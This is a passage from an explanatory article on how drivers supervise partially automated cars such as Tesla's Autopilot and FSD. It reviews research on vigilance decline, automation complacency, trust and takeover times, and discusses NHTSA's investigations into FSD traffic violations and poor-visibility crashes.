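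A driver who starts the trip short of sleep is in more danger. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar task in which people detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70 percent after 66 hours. Few drivers stay awake that long, but a single night without sleep also lowers sensitivity and slows responses, and the effect is worst in the early morning. Much of the loss occurs during lapses, which are probably very short episodes of sleep, and performance between them is fairly normal.

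Level 2 automation could help during such a lapse by keeping the car in its lane when a manual driver would drift out. But it may also remove the drift or jolt that would have prompted the driver to stop and rest.

Some activities that keep a driver awake also take their eyes off the road. Mishler and Chen cite an experiment in which people who read or watched videos were less likely to become drowsy than those who only supervised the car. Those participants had 20 seconds' notice before they had to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, so reading is not a solution, but a spoken question leaves the driver's eyes free to watch the road.

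### Does the decline happen on real roads?

The laboratory tasks differ from driving in ways that could make their results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared the classic vigilance decrement with the tasks used to study vigilance in driving and found "little overlap" between them. They concluded that the meaning of vigilance in real driving was still an open question.

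The hazards in these simulators were subtle. In the 2019 experiment, each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, and a dangerous one protruded about 38 centimetres into the lane. A broken-down lorry on a clear day stays in view for much longer. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) found that participants detected imminent hazards straight ahead equally fast however long they had been looking away, so such hazards seem to capture attention automatically.

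This helps when an error produces a looming obstacle, although a hazard that is already imminent may leave too little time to brake. Other errors produce no looming obstacle. When a car sets off through a red light, for example, the road ahead may be clear until another vehicle enters the junction.

Hazards are also much more frequent in the experiments than on the road, which biases the results in the other direction. Mishler and Chen's participants saw one about every 40 seconds. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one critical error per 2,000 miles, a driver averaging 60 mph would encounter one about every 33 hours, which is too rare to test with a reasonable number of volunteers. Since people are worse at catching rare signals, the simulator results may well understate how often real drivers miss an error of a given difficulty.

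Real drivers can also talk, look around and change their posture, which most laboratory participants can't. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people take over a simulated car when they met either a pedestrian or a crash scene, with no extra task, during a conversation, or while memorising things. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the extra task did. The study did not test whether conversation slows the decline in attention over a long drive, but together with the general-knowledge questions, its result suggests that talking to a passenger does little harm and may help.

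In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) had 27 people drive a simulator for 10 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with partial automation, then gave them a surprise test on the roadside billboards. People were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise them afterwards, when the automation was on. They gave some of their spare attention to the advertisements, which Eddine and colleagues suggest makes it harder to supervise the car.

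The most important objection is that people also get tired when driving manually. *Mind the road*, a study of brain activity in simulated driving, cites an estimate that fatigue contributes to about 100,000 crashes and 1,550 deaths a year in the United States. A decline in attention during automated driving is therefore evidence against automation only if it is worse than the decline during manual driving.

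Two experiments compared manual with partially automated driving. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) asked people driving a simulator in one of the two modes to pick out dangerously stopped vehicles. According to Eddine and colleagues' summary, performance didn't change over time in manual mode, but in automated mode drivers raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. This resembles the bottom row of the signal detection table, where sensitivity falls. If drivers had only become more cautious about responding, they would have raised fewer false alarms.

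In the other experiment, *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023) had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, both manually and with the Level 2 system on. They recorded response times to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more during automated driving than during manual driving. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to the design of the in-vehicle interfaces.

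This is stronger evidence than a simulator study can provide, because the drivers faced real traffic and real consequences. However, the detection task is a proxy for noticing a hazard. A slow response might mean the driver is inattentive or is giving the road priority, though it is hard to see why drivers would increasingly prioritize the road over time mainly when the car is steering.

The steeper decline under automation is therefore the finding least weakened by the objections, since it appears both in a simulator and on the road when compared with manual driving. The 30 percent drop and the half-hour timetable are much less certain because they depend on how rare and how visible the hazards are. There is also good reason to doubt that either depletion or boredom explains the whole decline. A maker that tries to measure the miss probability in a short trial with a fresh driver will probably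 get too low a figure.

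## How reliable automation teaches drivers to stop checking

Some drivers stop watching because the car has been reliable, even when they are not tired. If it handled a junction without fault yesterday and the day before, the driver may watch it less carefully today, or look at a phone. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked well.

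Complacency grows as drivers experience a system that works, so even a fully rested driver can be complacent from the first minute of a trip. This differs from the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch and which rest can undo. Complacent drivers are less likely to be watching when an error occurs, and even those who are watching and clearly see the hazard may wait for the car to deal with it.

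### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem predates cars that steer themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, including watching the automatic system for faults. The operator must then check the work of a system that the plant's owners installed because it does the job better than the operator.

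Bainbridge gave two reasons why this checking fails. One was the vigilance decrement, for which she cited Mackworth. The other was that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Bainbridge was sceptical of the obvious remedies. Managers can make operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but operators can do this without noticing the values. Engineers could add artificial failures to keep operators alert, but then the operators would stop trusting the system. She preferred alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, and held that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Automatic control often hides a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct. A car's lane centring might hide the sticking brake caliper in SAE's example by steering against the pull that would have alerted the driver.

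The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in and skills fade without practice. Owners of Level 2 cars usually get very little training.

### The 1993 flight-simulator experiment

Bainbridge was arguing from experience and earlier research. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

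The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. Both groups had been on watch equally long, so time on task alone can't explain the difference. The constant group also included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that people check less when a machine performs steadily, even if it performs poorly.

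When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to come from divided attention, with people who had several tasks taking attention away from the one the machine was already doing.

A Level 2 driver's only official task is to supervise the system, but drivers also deal with phone calls, messages and children in the back seat. It is therefore risky to test a system with volunteers who have nothing else to do, since they may supervise it much better than owners will.

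Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They linked it to automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that a decision aid has not flagged, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. A driver who assumes the road is clear because the car has not braked makes the first kind of mistake. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is a problem for Tesla's case for FSD, which counts owner education among its safeguards.

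### Can it be rational to check less?

Attention takes effort, so it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often. By definition, this is complacency only when someone checks less than the failure rate warrants.

A simple model shows what a sensible driver might do. Let *E* be the number of critical errors per mile, *m* the miss probability, and *L* the driver's loss from a crash. Suppose that every halving of the miss probability takes the same additional effort, with *a* setting the price of effort. The driver then chooses *m* to minimise:

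expected loss + effort = (E × m × L) + a × ln(1/m)

The minimum is at m = a / (E × L). The rate of crashes from missed errors, E × m, is then a / L, which does not depend on the software's error rate. If engineers halve the error rate, this driver lets the miss probability double, which makes driving more comfortable but leaves the crash rate unchanged. This holds until the driver is missing every error.

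If effort is instead assumed to be proportional to 1/m, halving the errors cuts these crashes by about 29 percent. Under either assumption, drivers can behave reasonably and still offset much of the safety that engineers gained.

The driver in the model also knows the error rate, but real drivers do not. Someone who has seen no critical errors in 3,000 miles can be 95 percent confident only that they occur less often than about once every 1,000 miles. The illustrative crash rate used earlier for manual driving was one every 700,000 miles. To be equally confident that the software makes critical errors less often than that, the driver would need about 2.1 million miles without one, more than anyone drives in a lifetime of commuting. Months of smooth trips feel like strong evidence, but a driver cannot tell from them how much supervision the software needs.

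A software update can make a driver's past experience with the system misleading. And drivers who consider only the risk to themselves when deciding how much to check may check far too little to protect people outside the car, such as cyclists.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with highly reliable automation (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Most or all of the researchers worked at Volvo Cars. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed video of 76 of these drivers in more detail (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

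The 76 drivers sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural-road track near Gothenburg. The car followed another car at up to 70 km/h and appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver was operating it from the back seat. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and that the system had limits, giving objects in the lane as an example. Participants who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

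After 30 minutes without trouble, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a balloon made to look like a car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Participants could have seen the object earlier, from a crest about 11 seconds before it, but the lead car then blocked their view again. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so ordinary inattention does not explain the collisions. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation.

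| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

The rule about hands made no noticeable difference, which recalls Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down numbers without taking them in. The drivers' level of trust made a very large difference. High-trust and low-trust drivers typically showed surprise at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before it and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

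Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the growth of an object in the driver's view as the car approaches it. A driver who expects to brake reacts when the object starts to grow quickly, but one who expects the car to brake accepts more growth before concluding that something is wrong, because a car that will brake late at first looks the same as one that will never brake. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

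Before acting in a silent failure, the driver must see the obstacle and also realise that the car will not respond to it. Trust in the automation delays that realisation.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the table suggests. Participants rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit a balloon had a reason to say they were relying on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. The track had no other traffic and a garbage bag doesn't look very dangerous, so some drivers may have felt little urgency. All 76 used the automation, so we can't tell from their results how many would have hit the object while driving by hand.

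Besides what drivers said afterwards, the evidence includes camera recordings of their glances during the uneventful half-hour. Of those who later crashed, 70 percent had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Their checking had apparently been poor well before the obstacle appeared, and the reminders had not fixed it.

### Where Autopilot drivers look

Staged emergencies on a test track reveal little about how people supervise their own cars on ordinary days, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded Tesla owners on real highways.

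In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues followed 16 owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, glances downwards and at the centre of the dashboard increased by more than 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. A vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so such an immediate change looks more like a habit. The drivers had presumably learned that they could do this without consequence, or had saved a task for when the car would be steering.

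Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off in non-critical situations. They built a statistical model of how long drivers looked in each direction and where they looked next. They wanted a quantitative reference for how automation changes glances, which is needed to estimate the effect on safety. In the group's work on Tesla owners, Autopilot use was associated with longer and more frequent glances away from the road.

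CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) objected to headlines claiming that the research had caught every Autopilot user being inattentive, and rightly stressed that eye patterns do not automatically imply distraction. A driver on an empty, straight highway can look at the navigation screen for a second at little risk, and a sensible supervisor would choose quiet moments to look away. This strategy protects drivers from hazards they can see coming, but much less from a sudden software error, which may happen when the road looks safe.

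Other researchers have lent partially automated cars to drivers new to the technology for about a month, to see whether such habits develop gradually. As the weeks passed, the drivers took their hands off the wheel and did other things more often. The samples were small, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But the trials support the idea that experience changes how people supervise, which a single simulator session cannot test.

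### The MIT finding that drivers stayed vigilant

Another MIT group, Fridman and colleagues (2019), reached a much more favourable conclusion from real driving. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they reported that the drivers in their dataset maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they anticipated or responded to difficult situations in good time, wherever they looked between those situations. This is a better measure than glances for judging the safety argument, because it concerns whether the driver steps in when needed.

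They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people reviewed each one until they agreed. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles and breaks down 8,682 tricky situations, a slightly different count:

- In 90.6 percent, the driver acted before the problem developed.
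- In 4.5 percent, the driver responded to it quickly.
- In none did the driver respond slowly or fail to notice.
- The remaining 4.9 percent fell into an "other" category.

These impressive results should count against any claim that supervising drivers inevitably stop paying attention. If the situations were a fair sample of all those where a driver needed to act, zero misses in 8,682 would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 1 in 2,900. That would be lower than the rates in most of the earlier worked examples.

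Fridman and colleagues probably did not examine a fair sample of tricky situations, because they looked for them around disengagements, and a driver who notices a problem usually disengages. If a driver failed to notice that the car was drifting, and the car recovered by itself, there would be no disengagement to examine. The method is therefore much more likely to find problems that drivers noticed than problems they missed. A missed problem that ended in a crash would be hard to overlook, but critical errors are rare, and a few drivers could miss many minor problems without ever crashing.

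The drivers were also Tesla owners from the early years of Autopilot, who may have been unusually interested in the technology. They presumably knew researchers were recording them. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the research fell well short of proving that safety concerns about Autopilot were unfounded, and criticised the researchers for relying on machine learning while avoiding the difficult questions about human behaviour.

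The frequency of the tricky situations matters most for applying the result to newer software. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles, or roughly 112,500 miles, and met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, or about every 13 minutes at 60 mph. Not all of these were Autopilot errors, but they often gave drivers a reason to take over and reminded them what the system could not do. According to complacency research, drivers should supervise fairly well under those conditions.

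The large share of anticipatory responses supports the same conclusion, because drivers have to know where problems develop to act before they do. An owner who commuted with early Autopilot could learn that it struggled at a particular exit and take over beforehand. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 26 professional safety drivers who also learned to steer, brake or take over early because they knew the software was defective.

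Drivers can prepare for mistakes they have learned to expect, but this defence weakens as the software improves. If a car handles a difficult exit correctly 500 times, its owner stops preparing for that exit. If the remaining errors follow no obvious pattern, the owner can't learn where to expect them. End-to-end networks may make this worse, since even their engineers can't inspect them to find out where they will fail.

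*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving-simulator experiment, suggests that drivers' anticipation of hazards is easily weakened. Most people responded to hazards proactively when driving by hand. With hands-off Level 2 automation, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left a smaller safety margin. Fridman and colleagues provide good evidence that drivers could supervise a system that often needed help, but that evidence does not show that they will supervise a far more reliable one equally well.

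### What users of newer systems report

Most research on FSD users so far consists of interviews. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, the earlier test version of FSD, described their complacency. One forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car demanded a takeover. Another said of first using the car, "I was just not paying attention". That driver can't have become inattentive because of months of good performance, so the system's reputation, or perhaps its name, may create some complacency before the owner has used it.

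Mukherjee and colleagues draw on 103 interviews with Autopilot and FSD Beta users. Some knowingly broke the rules for using the system, and others used it in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Mukherjee and colleagues blame the design more than individual recklessness, and think drivers intervene late partly because they can't see how the system makes its decisions. Interviews can help explain how complacency arises, but they can't establish how common it is, because people volunteer for them and choose what to admit. FSD Beta also made more mistakes than the current version.

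In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers of 99 vehicle models. The cars were using either their factory systems or openpilot, a third-party driver-assistance program. Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system disengaged.

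They also compared how the cars approached the vehicle ahead with a model of how people brake. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead was looming faster than the model predicted for a human driver. This suggests that many drivers do keep comparing the car's behaviour with what they would do themselves.

But Wang and Zhou started from takeovers, so their data, like Fridman's, omit cases where the driver should have taken over and didn't. To measure complacency in current FSD users, researchers would need to identify the software's errors independently of what the driver did, count how many the driver caught, and repeat the count as owners gained experience.

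## Noticing an error and taking over in time

A rested, attentive driver can still crash if the car's error leaves too little time to react. Takeover time is the time from a warning, or from the first visible sign of the error, until the driver steers or brakes effectively. It must be no longer than the time available, called the time budget. Researchers have measured takeover times in more than a hundred studies, but mostly in simulated cars that tell the driver when to take over, which Level 2 cars often don't do.

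### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is steering itself along a highway towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane. To avoid the lorry, the driver has to:

1. look at it;
2. recognise that it is stationary and that the car isn't slowing down;
3. decide to intervene, and choose between braking and steering;
4. move a foot to the brake or turn the wheel;
5. stabilise the car, by braking hard enough to stop or by straightening up after a swerve.

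The steps overlap, since a driver may move a foot to the pedal before deciding to press it. Recognising the problem is hard. Azimi and colleagues describe this recognition using Endsley's concept of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Someone driving by hand has to predict what a nearby lorry will do, but a supervising driver also has to predict what their own car will do, without having chosen its moves.

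*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take that input to be turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Takeover time therefore covers the first four steps but not the fifth. The review also cites research in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations. Most of the difference between fast and slow takeovers therefore probably comes from recognising and deciding.

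### How long drivers take

The best-known average takeover time is 2.72 seconds. According to Liang and colleagues, it comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 cases from the literature, whose averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeovers in real cars seem to be faster. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 of them, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds and averages for each manufacturer from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were presumably trained test drivers who expected trouble, so an ordinary owner may well be slower.

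Traffic and other tasks also affect the time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues in 2016, drivers heard an urgent alert in light, medium or heavy traffic, and some of them were having a phone conversation. Their average takeover times, in seconds, were:

| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, on phone | Older, no task | Older, on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
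| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Medium traffic added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds compared with light traffic, while the phone call added at most 0.4. A busier road presumably gives the driver more to understand before acting. Older drivers were no slower than younger ones in this experiment, but in another, where people were reading when a less urgent alert came, older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

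Takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers near the average and a minority taking much longer. The younger drivers in heavy traffic with no extra task averaged 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, about 44 percent would need longer than the average, and 1 in 20 would need more than 5.7 seconds. Times vary even more in non-critical takeovers. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment where they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

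Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human reaction time. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time take over quickly but poorly, because they tend to overreact. More time allows steadier control, but beyond a certain point it adds little safety, and a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

### When nothing announces the error

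Most of these experiments simulate Level 3 automation. The participant may be watching a video when the car reaches its limits and sounds an alert, which is when the researchers start timing. In a silent failure there is no alert, so they would have to start timing at the first visible sign of the error, which is often hard to pinpoint.

The published takeover times could be too long for Level 2, because a driver who is already watching the road doesn't have to look up from a video first. They could also be too short, because in a silent failure no alert prompts the driver to look or signals that the car needs help, so the driver has to work that out alone.

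One of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate shows how much an alert can help distracted drivers respond. People either watched a video or talked on the phone until the car alerted them to return to driving, using seven different combinations of sound, vibration and visual signals. The video watchers averaged about 1.9 to 2.4 seconds, slightly faster than the people on the phone with every combination. This does not show that videos are safer than phone calls in a Level 2 car, because the alert prompted the viewers to look up, and without one they might not have done so in time to avoid a crash.

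There is less evidence on silent failures. In the test-track experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues analysed, where the car gave no warning, drivers with high trust in the automation typically began steering 0.8 seconds later than those with low trust. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time.

Azimi and colleagues found that drivers taking over made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a pedestrian than for a stationary crash scene, perhaps because they had to guess where the pedestrian would go next. The researchers also cite work linking concealed hazards with later detection, harder braking and more collisions.

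### Two worked cases

A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres per second. Suppose the driver starts braking 2.5 seconds after the stopped lorry comes into view, and the car then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is:

distance = speed × takeover time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car travels about 78 metres before the driver brakes and 70 metres while braking, a total of 148 metres, or 4.7 seconds of visibility at 70 mph. If the driver brakes one second later, the car hits the lorry at about 47 mph.

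Swerving takes less room, if the next lane is free. Moving 2 metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes about a second, so 3.5 seconds of visibility would be just enough. But the car is then moving sideways at 4 m/s, and the driver has to straighten it before it leaves the road.

The 4.7 seconds assumes that the driver begins reacting as soon as the lorry is visible. A driver who expects the car to deal with the lorry will wait for the car to brake. If the car normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², it has to start braking about 163 metres away. If it doesn't, the driver has 15 metres, or half a second, to notice before passing the 148-metre point. If the car normally brakes at 4 m/s², it starts only 122 metres away. A driver who waits until then and takes another 2.5 seconds to act will hit the lorry at about 42 mph, although one who is ready to brake and needs only 1.1 seconds will stop in time. The supervising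 driver therefore has to either be ready to brake before the car has clearly failed, or brake early, when the car would probably have braked without help.

The other case happens at low speed. A car running FSD is stopped at a red light, then accelerates at 2 m/s² while the light is still red. If the path of the crossing traffic begins 6 metres ahead, the car reaches it in about 2.4 seconds. To stop short of it, the driver has to start braking within about 2.2 seconds of the car's first movement. Noticing the movement takes up some of that time, since the car travels only 25 centimetres in the first half-second.

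A driver waiting at a red light normally keeps a foot on the brake in an ordinary car, but probably not in a supervised one, because pressing the brake usually switches the automation off. If the car sets off, the driver also has to check the light again to tell whether this is an error, because the car usually sets off when the light has turned green.

The following table applies different takeover times to both cases, with the same hard braking.

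| Time until the driver brakes | Visibility needed at 70 mph | Where the car stops at the red light |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (average in manufacturers' data) | 106 m, or 3.4 s | 1.7 m ahead |
| 2.5 s | 148 m, or 4.7 s | 8.0 m ahead |
| 2.72 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 155 m, or 5.0 s | 9.5 m ahead |
| 3.52 s (average in heavy traffic) | 180 m, or 5.8 s | 15.9 m ahead |

On a straight highway in clear weather, a driver can see a lorry from well beyond all of these distances, so an attentive driver has time to spare. At the red light, only the driver in the first row stops before the crossing traffic. Speed is therefore a poor guide to how well a human can supervise a manoeuvre. An error that begins a few metres from danger may be impossible for most people to correct, even at walking pace. These cases are idealised. NHTSA studied real Autopilot crashes in the investigation that led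 to the 2023 recall, and examined how long the hazards had been visible before each crash.

### After the driver starts to act

Wang and Zhou's recordings of Level 2 takeovers on real roads show what happens during the last step, stabilising the car. Most drivers who braked or steered had started to do so before the system disengaged, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake is often what disengages the system, so this order of events is weak evidence of foresight.

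For each takeover behind another vehicle, Wang and Zhou calculated the time-to-collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The median time to resolve the conflict was about 2.1 seconds, and an estimated quarter of the conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

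The time-to-collision can keep falling after a takeover even when the driver brakes hard enough to avoid a collision, so a fall doesn't show that the driver braked badly. If a car is closing at speed *c* on a vehicle *s* metres ahead that keeps a constant speed, a steady deceleration of c²/(2s) is just enough to avoid a collision. But Wang and Zhou's equation implies that the time-to-collision starts to rise only when the deceleration exceeds c²/s, twice as much. A driver closing at 10 m/s on a car 50 metres ahead can avoid it by braking at a little over 1 m/s², but the time-to-collision will fall at first unless the driver brakes at more than 2 m/s². Some deterioration after a takeover is therefore normal, and the time budget has to leave room for it.

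Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 43 percent of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40 percent of those cases the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30 percent of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. This pattern is consistent with a silent failure, although the recordings can't show which component was at fault or which target the carmaker's own software had selected.

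### Why end-to-end errors are hard to anticipate

A driver who knows where an error is likely can do part of the takeover in advance by holding a foot over the brake and deciding what to do. End-to-end driving networks make it difficult to anticipate where errors are likely.

The owner of an older lane-centring system can learn its limits, such as faded lane markings or the end of the highway. FSD's limits are harder to learn because it attempts the whole trip. The network outputs a path whether it will handle a junction well or badly, and the driver may see no difference until the car moves.

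The car may also begin a manoeuvre without warning the driver. In the complaints behind NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation of such violations, some drivers alleged that FSD gave no warning of its next action as it approached a red light. Others alleged that it failed to detect the state of the traffic light correctly and show it on the screen inside the car. If the screen shows a green light when the real one is red, a driver who uses it to predict what the car will do is worse off than one who ignores it.

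Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. A local owner could have learned to expect the error there. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the problem at that intersection. But an update that changes the network may also change how the car behaves at other junctions, and the owner can find out which ones only by driving through them.

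End-to-end networks could be easier to supervise in one respect. Because they imitate human driving, their ordinary manoeuvres should look familiar, and a driver may quickly sense when something is odd, such as the car drifting towards the kerb. This familiarity would help much less when the car makes an error smoothly, such as pulling away from a red light as a good driver would from a green one.

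### NHTSA's two FSD investigations

NHTSA has two open investigations into FSD that bear directly on how much time drivers have to notice an error and take over. It opened PE25012, which covers traffic violations, in October 2025 with 58 incidents on file. Fourteen of these involved crashes or fires, and 23 people were injured, none fatally. NHTSA had reports of cars running red lights, entering opposing lanes, going straight from turn-only lanes, and turning from lanes marked for going straight.

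By asking whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", NHTSA concedes that drivers can react only so quickly. If the car gives the driver too little time to intervene, the driver may be legally responsible for an error that even an attentive person could not have corrected.

Forty-four of the 58 incidents did not end in a crash or fire, but this does not show how many errors drivers catch, because carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, while a driver who brakes in time may never report it. The complaints are also allegations that NHTSA has not yet confirmed.

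NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports when it wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), dated 3 December. It asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. Tesla must also supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show what the car had detected, what it planned to do, what information it gave the driver, whether it classed the driver as attentive, and when the driver steered or braked. For each incident, Tesla must also report the time between the first alert and the violation.

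Working out how often an error leaves enough time to take over would require these data. If attentive drivers in Tesla's logs had four or five seconds to respond, the crashes suggest that the drivers were the main problem. If they had only one or two seconds, better driver monitoring would have done little to prevent the crashes.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome of the investigation. Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA allowed five more weeks for a review of over 8,000 records of potential, unconfirmed violations, according to *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (Jain, 2026), an article on the investor site Stocktwits. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* listed the investigation among NHTSA's actions without reporting a result.

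The other investigation concerns warnings in poor visibility. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this degradation detection system, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars and, according to TTNews, could give the agency grounds to seek a recall.

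NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

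An alert one second before impact is almost useless at highway speed. At 70 mph, a car travels 31 metres in that second but needs 70 metres to stop under hard braking, not counting the driver's reaction time. A failure with such a late alert is silent for practical purposes, even though the driver technically received a warning.

Drivers can see fog for themselves, and SAE leaves them to judge whether to take over before any alert. But they can't see what the cameras see. Low sun may dazzle a camera while a driver with a visor can still make out the road, and the driver then has no sign that the car has a problem.

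Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have caused under-reporting over part of the period. In the document that opened the engineering analysis, which has the same title, NHTSA said it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also added six more recent incidents to examine. The case was still at this stage in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026).

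### When the driver's intervention does harm

So far the driver has either corrected an error or failed to. But a driver can also turn a safe situation into a crash by braking hard in front of a close follower, swerving into an occupied lane or pressing the wrong pedal. The crash-rate formula therefore needs another term:

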